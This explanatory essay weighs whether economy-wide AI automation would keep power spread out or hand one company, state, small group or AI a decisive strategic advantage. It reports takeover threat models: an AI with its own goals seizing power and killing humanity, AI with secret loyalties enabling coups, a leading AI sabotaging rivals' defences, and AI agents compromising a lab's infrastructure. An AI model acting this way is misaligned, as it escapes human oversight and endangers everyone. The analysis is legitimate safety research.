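# Whether economy-wide AI automation would spread power or give one actor a decisive advantage

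## What decisive advantage means and where the dispute began

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the work people are now paid to do. If they succeed, the world economy could grow far faster than it ever has, and whoever controls the AI systems could become very powerful. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how many actors would hold that power. Some expect a multipolar outcome, in which many firms and states hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Others expect one actor to pull so far ahead that nobody else could resist it.

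The usual term for the front-runner's position, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines another, in which a country gains the advantage through economic growth without attacking anyone.

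Under this definition, an actor can have a decisive advantage without ever using it. The advantage also depends on what everyone else can do. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a ruler might also have to be safe from every later attack. A weapon that could kill most of humanity would therefore not automatically give its owner a decisive advantage.

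### Three degrees of dominance

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it can coerce everyone else. In arguments about AI and power, people often confuse this with leading a market or producing more than half of world output.

Forethought reckons that a company making all of the world's most capable AI would control nearly all of the world's thinking labour, adjusted for quality. But it would own very little of the world's factories, machines and other productive physical capital. Forethought values that capital at about $400 trillion, so spending $1 trillion a year would not come close to buying a majority of it. The company would also have no army, so the government of the country it operates in could overpower it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's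 book. He thought somebody was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's resources and get away with it.

Half of world output matters, in Forethought's reasoning, because bigger economies might grow faster than smaller ones after full automation. Countries trade, so the contest would be between trading blocs. A country with a quarter of world output, about the American share today, would lose to the other three quarters trading among themselves, but one with more than half would face no larger coalition. This reasoning rests on the big assumption that followers cannot simply copy the leader's technology, which Forethought treats as the main uncertainty.

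Producing more than half of world output does not guarantee that an actor can make others obey. The United States and its allies already produce more than half by Forethought's estimate, and they clearly cannot dictate to China.

An actor can also gain coercive power without a large economy. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group argued that a project would only need to overpower the right part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Another cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had helped the Spaniards and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers.

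### Who would hold the power

The same group argued about the first years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. One participant thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities early and building more bombs quickly. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace found American domination plausible but added that any small group inside the United States would have struggled to bring it about.

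That distinction carries over to AI. There are four candidates for the role of dominant power:

- an AI system that pursues goals of its own
- a company
- a state, or a bloc of allied states
- a small group inside a company or a state

The fourth concerns human cooperation. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could replace these people with a workforce loyal to a single leader, or with systems that have secret, hard-to-detect loyalties. It considers the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

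An argument that one kind of actor could not gain a decisive advantage may not rule out another. Even if fierce competition kept any American AI company from dominating the others, the American government could still take control of all of them. Similarly, Forethought doubts that a country could easily stop its technology from leaking abroad, since its own firms would be competing to sell it there. A single company would find it easier to refuse such sales because it is better coordinated than a country. So would a small group that had seized a government and ran it with obedient AI systems.

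### How AI improves and spreads

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on expensive chips and is very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China.

Training a model produces a large file of learned parameters, or weights. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Diffusion is the broader term for technology spreading beyond its developers, whether by sale, imitation, staff moves or theft.

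Each running copy of a model is an instance, and a single model can run as millions of instances at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project the supply of AI chips through 2027 and estimate that it could support tens to hundreds of millions of continuously running sessions of today's best models, or about 1.9 billion sessions of cheaper models. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

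Developers can make AI better by adding compute or by improving the software, meaning the algorithms and training methods. The software feedback loop begins once AI does the software research itself. When AI systems find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more systems or smarter ones, so the next improvement comes sooner. Because the loop can run on the same chips, it could in principle happen inside one company. But it may stall if the research needs ever more compute for experiments.

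Broad automation is the use of AI for all kinds of work across the economy, including in shops, offices and laboratories. It would be very hard to keep secret because it happens in other people's workplaces and changes their jobs.

Either process might bring explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 30%, it would double in under three. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain. His definition covers only total output, not how it is distributed.

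### From the 2008 debate to AI 2027

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. They later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being slang for a sudden, huge increase in ability. Much of it concerned what Yudkowsky called "Local vs. Global Takeoff", where takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a local takeoff one project makes that transition and gets far ahead of everyone else, while in a global takeoff the whole economy speeds up together.

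Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

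Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, and the way early wins help bring later ones. He argued that these two factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

The two agreed on more than the debate's reputation suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when past wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added more, but they disagreed about which would matter most for AI. Hanson took comfort from history. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped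 out every rival form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily.

In his book, Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes to days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries), and thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand, he expected the first to complete the takeoff to gain a decisive strategic advantage and probably become a "singleton", a single power with no rival. Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, could not see how one small project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

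For a while, then, a fast takeoff and dominance by one actor seemed to go together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with historical cases that even a gradual takeoff could give one actor a decisive advantage.

The best-known version of the one-project story is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals, automates its own AI research during 2027 and soon has AI far beyond human ability. China steals one of its models and stays close behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and an AI with its own goals takes over and kills everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading projects, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up with power over humanity's future. The team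 later added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

The summary of AI 2027 includes three of the four candidates for dominant power among its takeaways: the AI systems, a small group that controls them, and the leading country. The order of events also matters. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a short account on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, AI vastly exceeds human ability by early 2028, but most of the economy isn't automated until about 2029.

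Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect roughly the reverse. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they forecast that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu defended a similar outlook in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which the host presented as a contrast to a recent interview with two members of the *AI 2027* team. They doubt an intelligence explosion is plausible, yet they expect an economy that doubles every year or two. The order of automation affects who gains power, because automating research first could let one organisation build an enormous lead before most people notice. If ordinary work is automated first, AI will already be running in many firms and countries, and governments will have had years of visible disruption to react to.

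The *AI 2027* team has since described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox introduced in 2026. In that future, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and use the delay to make AI safe and spread its power widely. The plan is a recommendation, so it does not contradict the team's warning about an unrestrained race.

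The competing views differ as much on the route to power as on the outcome. One is that broad automation, competition and quick imitation will keep power spread among many actors. Others think the software feedback loop will carry one project out of everyone else's reach. A slower version of this worry is that economic feedback will enlarge an early lead until followers cannot catch up, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call decisive economic advantage. Another view is that governments could take control of the leading developers and gather power that no company managed to hold. Some also fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through ordinary competition and delegation, without anyone seizing power.

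## The case that power stays spread out

No single author has set out the whole case for a multipolar outcome. Parts of it come from Robin Hanson, parts from the AI researchers Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, and one part from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In something close to their own terms, the argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence consists of thousands of skills that people improve separately. One small project cannot out-innovate a world that sells and shares its improvements.
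2. Most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs. AI will therefore arrive all over the economy and in plain sight, and it will depend on chips, factories and customers that no one developer owns.
3. Wealth, revenue and national power are very unequal, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of the total.
4. Inventions come when they are ripe. If one developer holds back, another will build much the same thing.
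5. AI will improve everyone else's defences as well as the leader's weapons.

### Thousands of small improvements

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson treated intelligence as average ability across a great many mental tasks. He pictured brains and software as big collections of modules, each good at something fairly specific, so raising overall intelligence means improving thousands of modules. A team that improves one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the result.

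Bostrom drew a graph in which one project's ability climbs past that of all humanity combined, while humanity's line stays flat. Hanson objected that the rest of the world is also innovating as hard as it can. If better software helps outsiders write better software about as much as it helps the project, the project gains no advantage. The project could keep its discoveries to itself, but then it would lose the revenue it needs to grow.

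Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Having heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal, that person might have imagined a blacksmith building an industry alone and threatening the town with it. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and it still takes thousands of people in many places to run it. Hanson allowed one exception, software copies of human brains. A copy that almost works is nearly useless, so the last step could bring a sudden jump.

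The argument depends on progress coming in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson noted that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the literature on innovation finds a few big advances among many small ones. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. His estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks very bad now, rested partly on his expectation that there would be no big jumps.

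Today's leading systems don't fit the idea of separate modules well, because one general model has many skills. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which announced a new model in November 2026, covers robotics, office work, chart reading and academic questions. The model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, while the best of the other models in the table scored 39.4%. But it led by only about two points at operating a computer and less than one at reading charts, and another model beat it on one rating of knowledge work. Hanson was probably wrong about how developers would build intelligence, but he may still be right that it's hard to be far ahead at everything.

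Hanson's point about sharing has held up less well. He thought a project had to choose between secrecy and revenue, but AI companies get both by selling access to a model, which lets customers use its skills without learning how to train one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) starts by acknowledging that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. Whether this secrecy lets a leader pull away depends on the frontier lag, the time a follower takes to match what the best model could already do.

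### Ordinary work before research

Secrecy would matter less if Erdil and Barnett's forecast in Epoch AI's essay on broad automation is right. They attribute only about 20% of the growth in US output per worker since 1988 to research and development, and they note that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They think automating labour of all kinds could make the economy grow at least ten times faster than it does today.

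They also think researchers are harder to replace than people assume. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight called for things like handling samples, using equipment and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

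They call the resulting change "diffuse and salient", meaning that it is spread over the whole economy and obvious to everyone because so many people lose their jobs. A developer could not avoid this by automating its own research, since it would soon need more chips for experiments. To speed up chip production, AI would have to work throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that feed it, so the developer would need many other people's cooperation.

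Using this forecast to predict who will hold power has two problems. First, economic value differs from power. Automated research in weapons, chip design or hacking might strengthen a country more than a much larger economic gain in retail would. Second, AI research looks much easier to automate than medical research. It happens almost entirely on computers, failed experiments usually do no harm, and few rules require a human to do the work. AI companies also know the job well, pay very high salaries for it and own detailed records of how their staff do it.

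Figures from 2026 allow a rough test of the order. For ordinary work, the best figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often they do at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

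That is a large improvement in thirteen months, and it supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. But the index covers only work that people can do remotely, and it measures ability, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers. The other models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. On this test, one developer's model scored about twice as high as the others listed, which counts against the claim that ordinary work will keep power spread out.

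AI models did less well in a trial listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. In November, the group gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch's staff are researchers who work in an office, so this is evidence against the early replacement of either researchers or office workers.

The figures from inside the AI companies mostly suggest the opposite, that research will be automated early. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before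 June. The ratio counts the agents' running time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three quarters of the research. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

Some details in the same reports support Erdil and Barnett. Very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and a human had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Their skills were also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Such agents could save researchers a great deal of time and still be unable to replace them.

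Anthropic's numbers are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that its own AI led less than 1% of its research and development in February and 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work, so the exact level is somewhat suspect, but measurement error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise.

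The most important question is whether any of this makes AI improve faster. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quoted an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity boost the company was then seeing, but suggested that a much smaller boost would be enough. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. She interpreted an investigation by her colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

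No company has fully replaced its researchers, so Erdil and Barnett's prediction could still come true. But they also argued that decades of partial automation, including coding tools, had sped up research only marginally, which they took as a sign of bottlenecks. A doubling of speed before researchers have been fully replaced suggests that the bottlenecks in AI research are less restrictive than they thought. The 2026 figures give little reason to count on years of visible disruption before research takes off. It is a separate question whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups, as the software feedback loop requires.

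### How power usually divides

Barnett also makes a more general argument from base rates. He looks at how wealth is divided among people, revenue among businesses and power among nations. These distributions are mostly heavy-tailed, meaning that a few holders have vastly more than the typical one. But he finds that one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total, and he infers that a single AI agent probably won't either.

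Suppose power follows a simple heavy-tailed pattern, in which the second-largest holder has half as much as the largest, the third-largest has a third as much, and so on. Among 200 holders, roughly the number of countries, the largest has about 17% of the total. Among five it has 44%, and between two it has 67%. So the precedents are less comforting if only a handful of developers can compete at the frontier.

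The conclusion also depends heavily on which precedents are chosen. Inside most countries the government holds nearly all the organized armed force, so a near-monopoly of coercive power is normal at that scale. Critics have also asked why relations between species shouldn't count as a precedent, since humans now decide the fate of most other large animals, including chimpanzees, and no balance of power protects them.

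The species comparison is a serious objection to the claim that people will stay in control, which is slightly different from the claim that power will stay spread out. Humanity dominates other animals without any one human being in charge, and AI systems could similarly end up with nearly all the power while it stayed divided among them. Barnett more or less accepts this possibility, and he doesn't promise that competition will keep people in control. In his alternative to a takeover, AI agents compromise and trade within a legal system descended from ours, and humans may keep substantial property and rights even if they become relatively powerless.

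Base rates also can't settle whether AI will break the pattern. When Barnett considers a single AI that improves itself far beyond all rivals, he relies on the arguments of Hanson and other sceptics of a sudden takeoff. If those arguments fail for AI research, the historical distributions aren't enough to support the conclusion. He tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%, and thought it might be considerably more likely in the very long run.

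### Inventions that come when they are ripe

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil now run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but they can't choose where it ends up. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step.

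The best evidence for this case is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The essay makes a similar argument about AI, inferring from chip sales that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Bans on exporting technology have also worked poorly. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

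Barnett and colleagues use all this to argue that full automation is inevitable, and they conclude that a developer can only hasten it or wait for others to do it. They don't discuss who would hold power afterwards. Their argument does seem to imply that no developer can block the technology by refusing to build it. But a developer could still profit enormously from getting there first, as two of their own examples suggest.

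One example is the telephone. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical designs on the same day in 1876. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The other example is the meeting of the Spanish and the Aztecs. The essay presents them as two civilizations that had separately developed irrigation, cities, currency and professional armies. They had converged on a great deal, but the Spanish were ahead in ships, steel and guns, and they conquered the Aztec empire. Even if inventions arrive in a fixed order and everyone eventually gets the same ones, a gap in timing can still decide who rules.

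### Defences that improve too

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely put air filters and virus sensors in our buildings.

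His main example is the scenario's worse ending, in which an AI kills humanity by releasing a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons and then triggering them with a chemical spray. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of three, and modestly stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission eighteenfold, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. He concedes that a biological war with an advanced AI would still be extremely dangerous, but argues that the defence doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a strong position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

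He names three conditions for this to work. The attacker must not control all the local police and security forces, must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks local control could go either way. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, since developers with good enough AI could find the bugs in their code before releasing it. He wants people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, to help them resist manipulation.

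In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. One incident can't refute Buterin's claim, which is about where security ends up after a long period of improvement, but it shows that a rich and technically expert company can still be behind on defence when attackers arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in the comments under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had already built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage.

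In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that AI would produce the defences. In *AI 2027* the best systems are all allied, so they could fail to produce defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. He thought Buterin's picture needed a much more multipolar world than the scenario's. Others noted that surviving a first strike is easier than winning the war that follows against a robot army built by the world's largest economies.

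Buterin accepts much of this. He writes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets so far ahead that nobody comes close to keeping up, which is why he wants AI technology to spread. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such a gap might open if growth rates keep rising, because even a small lead would then widen, whereas steady exponential growth would leave the ratios of power between AIs the same. His argument therefore shows how others might protect themselves if power stays spread out, but not that it will.

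Kokotajlo suspected that a six-month lead would be enough to beat the defenders. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that one would, because making an AI trustworthy would probably take a company more than three months. Tom Davidson answered that rolling out physical infrastructure would take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine. This holds if the leader needs factories and robots before it can overpower anyone. Kokotajlo worried about quicker routes, in which the leading AI sabotages its rivals' defences, drives them out of business with better products, or persuades politicians to merge them into its own project.

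## The case that one project could pull ahead

A six-month lead matters only if some project can get one and keep it long enough to use it. Bostrom thought this fairly likely. He compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival, which in past technology races has usually been a few months to a few years. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader will complete it before any rival begins its own.

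If the nearest rival is six months behind and the takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader spends more than five months as the only project with AI far beyond human ability. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival enters it six months after the leader, and both spend most of the decade in it, probably alongside many other projects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought a slow takeoff more likely to end in a highly multipolar world. Competitors would have time to bring their own systems to a similar level, and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its system in the meantime.

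### Thirty years squeezed into months

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo tried to make the case without assuming a fast takeoff. He assumed instead that Paul Christiano's slogan was right, and that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He first guessed that a country in the industrial era would have needed a lead of about thirty years to gain a decisive advantage. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only their ammunition supply would limit the newer ones. He gave the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country got that far ahead, because several great powers were always near the frontier and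 kept each other in check.

If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

Kokotajlo argued that a project can pull ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world, which Hanson had objected no project could do. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world has published 1,000 discoveries, the leader has 100 secret ones and the next project has 60. The leader can then use 1,100 discoveries and its rival 1,060, even though outsiders made most of them. If discoveries also help a project make more discoveries, the gap grows.

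To pull ahead, a project would have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up nearly as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Even a team that stole the leader's code might take months to learn to use it well, although AI tools could shorten that time. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

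He also thought investors would be patient. DeepMind was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year, and he saw no reason why investors wouldn't fund a leading project at a similar loss for about five years.

Parts of this argument are shaky. In Kokotajlo's example the lead narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster. One critic doubted the German example because the tanks would have run out of fuel, and Europe in 1910 could not have supplied more. Another pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have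 to double in size about seventeen times to catch up. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started just as small.

### Hoarding against selling

In reply, Christiano disputed the assumption that the leading project would hoard its technology. Companies sell access to their technology and spend the money on developing more. They also buy access to each other's private technology, so the leader's rivals could draw on far more than the public discoveries in the toy model. A project that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors, so it could buy less compute and would soon have worse technology.

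He expected the penalty for secrecy to grow as AI became more useful. A research project with little to sell loses little by keeping its work secret. Once its technology is valuable, it could grow much faster by trading, because it needs chips, energy and other physical capital from the rest of the economy. This would be true even if every invention were public.

Kokotajlo asked whether one project might have more compute than the others. Christiano answered that having more than all of them combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, so such a project would really be a coalition of states. He added that if it only had more than its largest rival, and size mattered so much, then investors' failure to put more money into it would be a serious market failure. Kokotajlo said he had meant more than any other single project, but he wasn't sure whether that implied a market failure.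 Christiano also argued that if a project's private technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could have taken over the world just by selling products. One reply was that somebody would eventually nationalize, tax or copy such a company, however good its products were.

They also disagreed about where AI progress comes from. Kokotajlo emphasized rare, gifted people talking to each other, while Christiano emphasized compute, energy, data and other software. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested a small part of this by training small models on different combinations of the public datasets and public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The larger gain from data fits Christiano's emphasis, but data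 improves largely through clever filtering and selection, which a company can keep secret as easily as an algorithm.

Wei Dai, another participant, gave the best answer to Christiano, suggesting that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do this, which weakens Christiano's objection as well as Hanson's. But they still give up some of their advantage, because customers can use the model to speed up their own research.

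Kokotajlo's own answer, that investors would wait, was less convincing. He came to accept that in a very fast-growing economy, whoever could afford the leading project one year might be poor compared with the people funding its competitors a few years later. He then suggested that a government could get around this by taxing the whole booming economy and spending the money on a secret project. The project would never have to sell anything, and its budget would grow with the economy.

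By the end they agreed that a state could gain a decisive advantage. Christiano thought it quite possible for a major power to pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. He still doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo agreed that a state's involvement made a decisive advantage significantly more likely, but he still thought a company could gain one. He later explained that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, rather than by fighting it. He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken control of the company.

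### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo later found that he had made a serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught it.

If a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, rivals need three years to catch up. Suppose the field then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, mostly because of public discoveries. The same 300 ideas now give the leader less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, which is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead at the old speed. Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also shortens the lead.

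The result is different if every project hoards everything. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

The leader's chances therefore depend on how much of its progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He otherwise thought the correction made such an advantage much less likely, though he was still puzzled by the many sudden upsets in the balance of power throughout history.

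### The software feedback loop

The software feedback loop could make that share very large, because a company's AI systems would make the discoveries on the company's own chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort (which also includes the compute used for experiments), and more effort produces better AI.

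Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and research labour grows in step with software efficiency. If efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, each round takes longer.

The bottleneck objection is about experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million brilliant AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and adding more and more labour eventually achieves almost nothing. With labour *L*, compute *C* and equal weights, research effort is

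E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. A fairly pessimistic value is 0.7. If compute is fixed, ten times the labour then gives 2.4 times the research effort, a hundred times the labour gives 3.7 times, and no amount of labour gives more than about five times. At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the effort, but after a tenfold increase it adds only 0.27%. The loop therefore loses almost half its strength by the time the software is ten times as efficient. Unless it was very strong to begin with, it fades within that factor of ten.

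The best evidence on this is METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the estimated speedup is 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of it. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Cotra estimated how much research labour it would take to double the overall rate of AI progress. Since part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, software improvements would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumed an elasticity of 1, with labour and experiments equally important, so labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at roughly ten times, which is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally reported.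 The company also reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. From this, Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, more cautiously inferred that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive.

Cotra's figures do not rule out the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.7, ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.4 times, which is inside her range. The two assumptions give clearly different results only later, when the pessimistic one allows at most about five times the effort and hers has no ceiling. Davidson similarly thinks the doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Anthropic also redacted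 METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. This could also slow the loop, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could never reach the necessary scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the loop, but only slightly, based on a guess about how companies measure their algorithmic progress. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

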